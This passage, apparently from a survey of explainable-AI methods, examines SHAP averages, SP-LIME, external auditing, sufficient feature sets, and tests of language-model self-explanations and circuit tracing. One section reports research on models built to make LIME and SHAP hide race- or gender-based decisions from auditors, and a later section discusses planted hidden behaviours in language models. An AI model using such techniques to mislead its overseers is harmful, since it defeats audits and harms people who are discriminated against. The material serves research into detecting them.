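Together the eight explanations determine Model A completely, because the values in each row add up to the score minus the average of 0.5, but the column of scores alone also determines it. Reading every explanation soon becomes impossible as features are added, since twenty yes/no features make more than a million kinds of applicant. Anyone who wants to understand a realistic model from its explanations has to pick out a few or summarise them all, and both lose information.

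### Picking representative cases

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way of picking cases in the paper that introduced LIME. Their procedure, SP-LIME, first explains every case in a dataset. It adds up the absolute weights that each feature $j$ receives, which gives the feature's overall importance $I_j$. It then looks for a set $V$ of at most $B$ cases whose explanations cover as much importance as possible, where $B$ is the number of explanations the user is willing to read:

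$$\max_{|V|\le B}\;\sum_j I_j\cdot\mathbf 1\bigl[\text{feature } j \text{ appears in the explanation of some case in } V\bigr]$$

The procedure adds one case at a time, always the one that increases the total most. This avoids redundancy, because a case that only repeats features already covered adds nothing. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that fitting a separate LIME model to every case can take a lot of computation. It also describes a test in which people chose between a classifier trained on biased data and one trained on cleaned data. They chose correctly more often when they saw SP-LIME's cases than when they saw random ones.

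In Model A, SP-LIME can reach full coverage with a single case. If LIME halves a sample's weight for each feature that differs from the case being explained, it gives all three features a non-zero weight for a high earner with neither a default nor a guarantor. Once SP-LIME has picked this person, a low earner would add no more coverage than another high earner. The user may therefore see two high earners, for whom the default has twice the weight of the guarantor, and never find out that the weights are the other way round for low earners. This can happen because SP-LIME counts a feature as covered even if the model uses it differently in other cases.

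### Averaging SHAP values

A more common summary is the average absolute SHAP value of each feature over the dataset. Without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would cancel out. In Model A, the averages are 0.25 for the default, 0.25 for the guarantor and 0.125 for income, so income ranks last even though it determines which rule applies.

Income comes last because it has no effect on average. Model A approves half of high earners and half of low earners. Income still matters to as many people as the default or the guarantor does, since changing any one of the three alone would reverse the decision in four of the eight rows. But it matters only in combination with the other two features, and SHAP splits the effect of each combination equally between the features involved. The default also has an effect of its own, because the model approves three quarters of applicants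 without one and a quarter of those with one. A quarter of the default's total comes from low earners, even though their decisions never depend on it.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of summary practical for models that combine many decision trees. Its method, TreeExplainer, uses the structure of the trees to calculate SHAP values. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ end points each, depth $D$ and $N$ features, it reduces the work from the order of $TL2^N$ steps to $TLD^2$, according to *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, a study that used the method on a vision system for cars. With 20 features and a depth of 5, that is about 42,000 times fewer steps. An analyst can then explain every case in a dataset and combine the results into a picture of the whole model. Each explanation is accurate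 for its own case, whereas a simple model that imitates the complex one across all cases usually gets some of them wrong.

This argument is stronger for plots than for averages. The SHAP software can plot a feature's SHAP values for every case at once. In Model A, the values for people with a default form two clusters, at −0.375 and −0.125. An analyst who coloured the points by income would see that one cluster contains only high earners and the other only low earners. So the pooled values contain information about the switch between rules that the average discards. But the analyst has to think of colouring the points by income, even though income ranks last by average.

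Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who used such tools, and all ten relied on rankings by average absolute value somewhere in their work. The researchers, who included Lundberg, compared this ranking with three others calculated from the same SHAP values:

- the range, which is the largest value minus the smallest
- the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5%
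- the share of cases in which the feature is among the three with the largest absolute values

One of their models predicted from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000. Capital loss ranked eighth by average and second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain had a higher average than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Seven of the developers then worked with all four rankings and became less sure that they understood the model. Several used the disagreements between rankings as a starting point for finding errors, but they worried about the time this would take.

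Choosing another ranking doesn't help with Model A. Income has a range of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for each of the other features, and it doesn't have the largest value for any applicant. These summaries all consider one feature at a time, but income affects the model's output only through the other features.

### Dropping a feature with a small average

Analysts also use the averages to decide which features a model could do without. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this isn't safe, even when a feature's SHAP value is zero for everyone in the population. The paper's counterexample uses data that lie on a ring, but a table of nine scores is enough to show the problem. Suppose only the four combinations in bold occur, all equally often.

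| | Small loan | Medium loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.2 |
| Medium income | **0.5** | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| High income | 0.8 | **0.4** | 0.8 |

For the low earner with a medium loan, learning the income first lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.4, while learning it after the loan size raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6. The two changes cancel out, so income has a SHAP value of zero. The changes are reversed for the high earner and zero for medium earners, so income has a SHAP value of zero for them too. Yet among people with medium loans, low earners score 0.6 and high earners score 0.4. The cancellation depends on the scores of low and high earners with small or large loans. No such people exist, but SHAP uses these scores because it combines one person's income with other people's loans.

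Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore average over the "extended distribution", in which each feature keeps its usual frequencies but varies independently of the others. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that can occur in this distribution, the model's output never depends on that feature there. In the example, the average for income rises from 0 to 0.05. To make this correction, an analyst only has to shuffle each column of the data separately before running the standard software. However, the average now includes imaginary people, and a feature may look important only because of them.

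For averages that are small but not zero, they prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and a feature's average over the extended distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that ignores the feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon$$

where $x$ also comes from the extended distribution. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation to SHAP values, even if it approximates them badly. For income in Model A, the bound is $9\times0.125=1.125$. Squared errors cannot exceed 1 here, so the theorem gives no reason to drop income. The best function without income has an error of 0.125, because it can only guess 0.5 for the half of applicants whose decision depends on income.

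The bound also weakens quickly as features are added. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 never produces a squared error above 0.25. With 20 features, the average would have to be below 0.000625 for the theorem to guarantee anything better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to find out when the common practice of selecting features with SHAP is sound. They say that better methods exist and don't recommend SHAP as a first choice.

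### Auditing explanations from outside

Unlike an analyst at the lender, a campaign group doesn't have the model and can't recalculate the explanations, but it could ask thousands of applicants for their decisions and explanations and pool them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an auditor in this position. The auditor tries only to check whether the explanations are true, not to reconstruct the model.

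In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within that region. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who meets the anchor's conditions, and the rule gives all of them the same decision. An explanation fails if its rule gives a different decision from the model for at least a share $\gamma$ of the people in its region. The auditor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and must estimate the share of all explanations that fail.

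The only evidence for or against an explanation is the decisions that other people in its region received. The audit therefore depends on $\lambda$, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there are models and explanations for which the number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. They also give a method that succeeds with about

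$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\epsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the final estimate, and $\epsilon_1$ is the permitted imprecision in the threshold $\gamma$, as a fraction of $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon_1=0.5$, the second term is $400/\lambda$. If every region covers a quarter of the population, as the anchors for Model A do, that makes 1,600 cases. If the smallest covers one person in a million, it makes 400 million.

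Very small regions are common when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a population spread over three nested spheres, where the model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. A weighted-sum explanation for someone on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. They expect anchors to remain auditable on tables with few features, because the anchor method searches for wide coverage.

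SHAP falls outside the framework. Unless the provider adds a stability guarantee, SHAP values come with neither a region nor a rule, so the auditor has no claim to compare with other people's decisions.

An explanation can pass the audit and still mislead, like the anchor given to Model A's refused applicant, which mentions a guarantor. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations cannot establish trust in these high-dimensional settings, and an auditor needs more access to the model. For example, an auditor who could submit invented cases could place as many as necessary inside one small region.

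### Finding a sufficient set of features

Even with full access, some explanations take too long to compute. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines how this computing time differs between local and global explanations of the same type. A set of features is sufficient for one case if fixing those features at the case's values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. For the refused applicant, income and default form a sufficient set, and so do default and guarantor. A set is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every case, which means that features outside it never affect the model's output.

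A single case can have many minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a model approves anyone who answers yes to at least ten of twenty questions. For an applicant with twenty yeses, any ten answers are sufficient and no nine are, so this one approval has 184,756 equally short explanations. Globally, the model has only one minimal set, which is all twenty questions. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global set is always unique if the model doesn't give everyone the same output. If the output doesn't depend on anything outside one set, or on anything outside another, then it can't depend on anything outside their overlap.

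Uniqueness can make the global set easier to find. A program can start with all the features and remove each one that the model ignores, and the order makes no difference. For one case, different orders may lead to sets of different sizes, and finding the smallest may require a search through a huge number of combinations. Bassan and colleagues compared three types of model:

| Model | Smallest sufficient set for one case | Smallest globally sufficient set |
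|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a threshold | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No method can solve every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They believe $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are harder still.

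If the model is a weighted sum, a program can rank the features by how much they contribute to one applicant's result and select them in that order until the rest can no longer change it. The global question is harder, because a feature with a tiny weight still matters if some combination of the others comes close enough to the threshold. Finding such a combination is a version of subset-sum, the classic hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. For a decision tree, a program can answer the global question by comparing every pair of end points with different outputs and checking that the chosen features distinguish them.

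These results concern the worst case as models grow, so a short tree with six features is still easy to explain either way. For neural networks, the global problem is easier than the local one, but it can still take a long time to solve because it requires one run of a verification program per feature, and each run may be slow.

A "global" explanation here is one that holds for all cases, but it doesn't describe everything the model does. The globally sufficient set for Model A is income, default and guarantor. Of the 256 possible models that give a yes or no for every combination of three yes/no features, 218 use all three. These all have the same global explanation as Model A, including the model that makes the opposite decision to Model A every time.

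*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) uses "global" for a more informative kind of explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees a particular output. One example is the rule that Model A refuses any applicant with a high income and a default. Together with the three corresponding rules for other applicants, it describes the whole of Model A. But each rule alone covers only a quarter of the population, like the anchor it resembles.

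### Sufficient on average

Strict global sets often include nearly every feature, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, acknowledge. They therefore study sets that are sufficient with a chosen probability $\delta$:

$$\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\Pr_z\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr)\Bigr]\ge\delta$$

The formula measures how often a random person $x$ and a second person $z$ who matches $x$ on the features in $S$ get the same output. In the local version, $x$ is always the person whose decision needs explaining.

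In the local version, adding a feature can make an explanation worse. Model A gives 75% of people without a guarantor the same refusal as the applicant, but only 50% of high earners without one. A program that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains unnecessary features. The global average never falls when a feature is added, so removing features one by one reliably leads to a set with no unnecessary features. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this takes polynomial time for any model that produces its outputs in polynomial time, if a fixed dataset stands in for the population. The local problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and for combinations of trees.

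Relaxing the requirement also means the explanation is no longer unique. In Model A, whichever of the three possible pairs of features people are matched on, 75% of them get the same output. A program asked for a probability of 0.75 could therefore choose default and guarantor and leave out income.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for the best set of features of a given size and show what can go wrong when a program builds the set one feature at a time. In one of their artificial models, one feature helps a little on its own, while the others help only when they are all present. The step-by-step method picked that one feature and then usually stopped, with an error of 0.25. Their method, which looks for the combined effects directly, found the full set in all 40 runs. On the real datasets in their main comparison, it took up to 41 minutes to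 find five features, while the step-by-step method took less than a second.

They also explained a neural network trained on a credit dataset with 20 features, which they had reduced to yes/no questions. The best three questions were whether the applicant had no checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100. Two random applicants with the same three answers got different outputs 24.7% of the time. If the eight groups defined by these answers were all equally mixed, about 86% of each would get one decision and 14% the other. The explanation doesn't show which groups the network tends to refuse. Koriche and Bounia state that a global explanation in this sense is a set of features and not a rule.

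### Regions, imitations and average curves

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) try to combine the local and global views. They argue that an attribution method should give no importance to a feature that neither influences the output nor is statistically related to the features that do. They show that LIME and SHAP both violate this principle, even with independent features and exact calculations. Model A's refused applicant illustrates the criticism, since both methods count the missing guarantor against a high earner.

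Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse predictions become when a feature is left out. It then groups cases in which a feature has similar importance and uses the average within each group as the explanation for its members. For Model A, if importance is the squared error of the best prediction of the score without the feature, this produces four groups of equal size.

| Applicants | Income | Default | Guarantor |
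|---|---|---|---|
| High income, either a default or a guarantor | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| High income, both or neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Low income, either a default or a guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low income, both or neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The refused applicant belongs to the first group, where only the default matters. Over the whole population, all three features average 0.125, so income no longer comes last. The table also shows that the model treats high and low earners differently, which no single ranking could show. It doesn't give the direction of each feature's effect, so a reader would still have to check whether a default helps or harms. With more features, the analyst also has to find the groups from data and choose a measure of prediction error, and those choices affect the result.

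A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the complex one across all cases. Analysts often use decision trees for this, as the survey *Decision trees* describes. A tree can match Model A perfectly by checking income first, then defaults for high earners and guarantors for low earners. But standard tree-building software picks whichever question helps most at each step, and income alone doesn't help at all, so the software starts with defaults or guarantors instead. If the analyst allows two questions per applicant, the resulting tree agrees with Model A in only six of the eight cases. A program that searches for the best tree of that depth would find the perfect one, but it would need more computation. The analyst can measure how often a surrogate agrees with the model, but a score of 75% would not show that a better tree of the same size exists.

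Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes when the analyst sets one feature to the same value for everyone. In SHAP's notation, each point on the curve is $v(S)$ with a single feature in $S$. For Model A, the plot falls from 0.75 to 0.25 for a default and rises from 0.25 to 0.75 for a guarantor. For income it is flat at 0.5, which a reader could easily take to mean that income is irrelevant. A plot of income and default together reveals the interaction, because the default matters only at high incomes. But with 20 features, there are 190 pairs to look at.

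Correlated features can reverse the direction of the curve. In the example with loan sizes, the average score rises with income from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6, but among real people with medium loans it falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The plotted average is correct, but it includes combinations of income and loan size that no real person has, and a reader needs to know the data to notice this.

### Reading the model itself

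Rudin proposes training an interpretable model instead, so that nobody has to reconstruct its logic from explanations. She expects that a suitable one often exists, because if many different models fit the data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She accepts that finding it may take more computing power and more knowledge of the subject than training a complex model. Model A's two-question tree, for example, is easy to read, but a standard search misses it.

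One reply is that a readable model can still be hard to analyse. A weighted sum shows all its weights, yet working out which features could ever change a decision is coNP-complete. Ordyniak and colleagues find similar difficulties with decision trees and lists of if-then rules. This matters less in consumer credit if the model has only a few features, since a computer can check all 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no features almost instantly. Its importance also depends on what the reader wants to know. "Approve anyone with at least ten yeses out of twenty" describes a model completely and readably, although a single approval under it can have 184,756 minimal explanations.

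The other common reply is that a simpler model may be less accurate. A lender can test this by training both kinds of model on the same records.

Interpretable models also help only those who can see them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect companies to resist publishing models they regard as valuable intellectual property. A simple model would still be much easier for the lender's own validators to check, and a regulator with access could read it directly. But applicants who receive only a reason for their refusal would not see the model.

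## Tests on models whose faults or reasoning can be checked

A researcher who trains a model to have a particular fault knows that an accurate explanation of its outputs should mention that fault. If the explanations leave it out, the explanation method has failed on that model. Language models can also explain their own answers in ordinary words. A researcher can check such an explanation by asking the same model related questions and seeing whether the explanation predicts its answers.

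### Discrimination that the explanations hid

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender but whose explanations usually ranked a harmless feature first. They had in mind an operator who wants to use a discriminatory model but must let customers and regulators examine it.

LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial cases, many of which describe people who could not exist. A model can treat these cases differently from real applicants, and the explanation then mostly describes the model's decisions on the artificial cases.

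Suppose a loan form records each applicant's gender in five separate places, and on real forms the five entries always agree. A sixth entry shows whether the form arrived on a weekday. When the five gender entries agree, a model approves men and refuses women. When they conflict, it approves weekday applications and refuses the rest. Only four of the 64 combinations of entries can occur on real forms, and in all four the decision depends on gender alone. But a weighted sum fitted to all 64 combinations with equal weight gives the weekday entry a coefficient of 0.94 and each gender entry only 0.06.

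Slack and colleagues tested this on data about 6,172 defendants assessed with COMPAS, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often explanations ranked the harmless feature first instead of race or gender, for models built with one such feature to hide the discrimination. The last column shows how often the models designed to fool SHAP still made the discriminatory decision.

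| Data | LIME explanations misled | SHAP explanations misled | Discriminatory decisions kept (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models designed to fool LIME kept all of their discriminatory decisions. Discrimination was harder to hide from SHAP, and the models designed to do so lost some of their discriminatory decisions. When two harmless features were used to hide the discrimination, SHAP's failure rate fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the fixed total that SHAP values must add up to, which tends to spread the values over several features.

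Running SHAP alongside LIME exposed the models designed to fool LIME, but trying several kernel widths, as Molnar advises, did not. A regulator with the lender's real decisions would not have needed either method, because counting approvals among men and women would have revealed discrimination this extreme. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), which uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as a reference.

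### Faults that nobody suspects

Most developers are hiding nothing, but they don't know what is wrong with their model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a detail that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

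They tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods map the pixels that contributed to the output. Concept methods measure how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has defined. The third kind ranks the training images by their influence on the output.

When a faulty model processed a tagged hand X-ray, the maps highlighted the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from sound models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. The maps could therefore seem to confirm a developer's suspicion about the tag even when the model didn't use it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

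A developer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pick out tagged images. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods gave rather different maps for faulty and sound models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But the developer would need a sound model for comparison to notice the difference, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. People who had not been warned about spurious signals gave faulty models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people who knew about the possible signals, only those using the concept method rejected the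 faulty models, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a measure that works for all types of explanation and concluded, more hopefully, that some of them may be effective at detecting unknown signals.

The word "Posting" led Ribeiro and colleagues to an unsuspected fault in their classifier of religious posts, but any reader could see that the word had nothing to do with religion. A postcode that stands in for race would be harder to notice, because postcodes are ordinary in a credit file.

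Both experiments prove that a method can miss a known fault. They cannot show how often this happens with models in use, because the researchers chose the faults and made them extreme. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, but they cite a similar experiment on text in which success depended on the task, the signal and the data.

### Predicting a language model's other answers

An explanation in words often implies something general. If a language model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test of counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets people infer the model's answers to related questions. "Counterfactual" here means only that the question changes, and the answer may well stay the same.

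In their procedure, a language model first writes related questions. People then read the explanation and infer how the explained model would answer each one, setting aside questions for which the explanation implies no answer. If $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer people infer for question $x'$ and $f(x')$ the model's real answer, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf 1\bigl[h(x')=f(x')\bigr]$$

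A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in $C^*$ differ more from one another. "Humans do not eat meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general, whether or not it predicts the answers better.

On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. How plausible people rated an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more predictive.

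Precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, since a reader might have guessed the answers without it. Later studies therefore measure predictions with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words. The predictor first works from the original question, the answer and the new question, then predicts again with the explanation added.

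In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a test of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The explanations helped both people and language models predict the answers. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two predictor models and by about 15 for the stronger, which gained less because it already did better without explanations. The gains also varied with how the researchers had changed the questions. Some of the improvement may come from predictors making guesses they would otherwise have declined to make.

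Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, obtained favourable results for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns more than $50,000. Each related question came from another real record that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as predictors, and the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

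$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models, although accuracy itself rose by only 4 to 11 percentage points. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Such an explanation would mislead someone checking for discrimination. In the income questions, however, predictors were no more likely to be misled when a person's race, sex or age changed. They were misled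 more often when education or occupation changed.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain was 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for models' own explanations. So about nine tenths of the benefit came from reading any capable model's reasons for that answer. The remaining 2 to 4 points are evidence that models know something about themselves that other models don't. A language model asked to explain the output of a lender's separate scoring model would not have even this small advantage.

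The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit such explanations. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and asking for an explanation can make its answers worse. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per question in their main test, but they measured the effect of randomness for two models. A predictor that always picked the model's most common answer would have achieved gains of 78% and 91%, compared with 36% and 35% for the explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall. They also accept that an average gain gives no assurance about the worst cases.

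### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that had arisen on its own. Their system, CHIVE, runs a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected responses. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in some code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

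Karvonen and colleagues used the known answers from these experiments to test three tools that translate a language model's internal activity into words. A predictor model read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. This held for both of the models being explained and for predictors from three developers.

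The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into the model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to spot because it shows up as something foreign to the conversation. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, for instance, a tool may find that word active although nobody has mentioned it. Natural behaviour more often depends on something already in the prompt, which the tools seldom identify as the cause. When edits did change the behaviour, one tool's output included an explicit causal link only 0.6% of the time.

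A tool's success on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that it will find natural ones. The negative result is also limited, because Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviours with a clear cause that an edit could reveal, and they don't know how accurate the best possible predictor would be. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit without the tools, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for ordinary models, so the tools would matter most where no such experiment is possible.

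Training can make language models better at predicting their own behaviour, but the improvement may not carry over to new situations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would help a predictor anticipate their answers to changed versions of a question. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method improved results by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but by only 2 on ordinary test questions.

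Karvonen and colleagues' own training used natural behaviour and carried over better, both to new kinds of conversation and to planted hints. The models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their response. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

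They also found no sign of special self-knowledge, because a second model trained on the same data predicted the first one's behaviour just as well. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who compared explanations written without such training. The comparison also involved only two small models.

### Tracing the steps behind one response

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce one piece of output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the current method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method builds a graph in five steps.

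1. They train a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons do. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the second network uses far more units, up to 30 million, of which only a few are active at once. Many units correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. (The researchers call them features, but they are not items of input data.)
2. They adapt this replacement to one prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another, and add a correction wherever the two networks still differ. The replacement then gives exactly the original output.
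3. They calculate how strongly each active unit contributes to later ones.
4. They remove the less important units and links, and group units with similar roles by hand.
5. They test the result on the original model by suppressing or activating a group of units and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the third step, the link from unit $s$ to unit $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

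where $a_s$ is the activity of the first unit and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The links into a unit add up to its total input.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed units for Dallas activating units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut that bypassed Texas. They then suppressed the Texas units and activated units for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is direct evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, evidence that no list of feature attributions provides.

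Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even these show only a small part of what the model did.

Some of the graph's failures have known causes. The graph copies the model's attention patterns, so it cannot explain those patterns. When the model chose 1945 from a list of possible end dates for the Second World War, the graph showed it picking the letter that labelled the correct answer, but not how it had identified that answer. The corrections from the second step leave another gap, because nobody can interpret them. They made up almost everything the graph showed for the words of one deliberately garbled request, which the model refused.

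Reading a graph takes considerable expertise. Removing the less important parts leaves a tenth of the units, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Even so, hundreds of units and tens of thousands of links can remain, and someone has to work out what the units represent. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces the graphs for popular models whose weights are public, but people still have to interpret them.

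### From one prompt to a general mechanism

An attribution graph is a local explanation, even though it describes the inside of the model. Its attention patterns and corrections come from one prompt, so the connection weights may be different for another. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adapted replacement to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function near one point but becomes less accurate farther away. LIME's weighted sum also becomes less accurate away from the input it explains.

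A model can also use different units for the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no unit that was active for all of them. A graph also leaves out inactive units, which can be just as important. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has units that lead it to decline a question, and recognising a familiar name switches them off. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher must find out why those units were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their cases as proof that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, without guaranteeing that it operates in others.

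Some connection weights in the replacement network are the same for every prompt, so they could in principle describe its general logic. But the network has so many units that many strongly connected pairs are never active together, and their connections never affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to connections between units that are often active together. This made more of the connections intelligible, but the method works poorly for units that suppress one another, and most connections across the whole network remained hard to understand. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that explaining natural behaviour may require this kind of access to a model's weights or circuits, but they did not test this.

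Ameisen and colleagues had more success with addition by looking only at units active on sums of two numbers below 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the total along one path and works out its last digit along another. For 36 + 59, units for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activate units for totals ending in 5, and the other path places the total in the nineties. When the researchers suppressed the units for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The general connection weights showed the same arrangement for other sums.

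Addition suited this approach because there are only 10,000 such sums, so the researchers could record how each unit responded to every one. They had mislabelled several units when they looked only at examples from ordinary text. They expect much more difficulty with behaviour such as refusing requests, where the differences between units are subtler and nobody can list all the inputs.

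## Experiments with people who receive explanations

An accurate explanation helps only if its reader draws the right conclusions from it. To test whether readers do, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different explanation of the same outputs, and compare how well the groups do at a task. Some experiments ask people to predict the model's outputs for other cases, which shows whether they have learned anything about its decision function. Others ask people to spot wrong outputs, which also requires some knowledge of the subject, such as what makes a borrower reliable.

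### Predicting the model's other outputs

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students received one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME
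- anchors
- a series of small edits leading to a counterfactual
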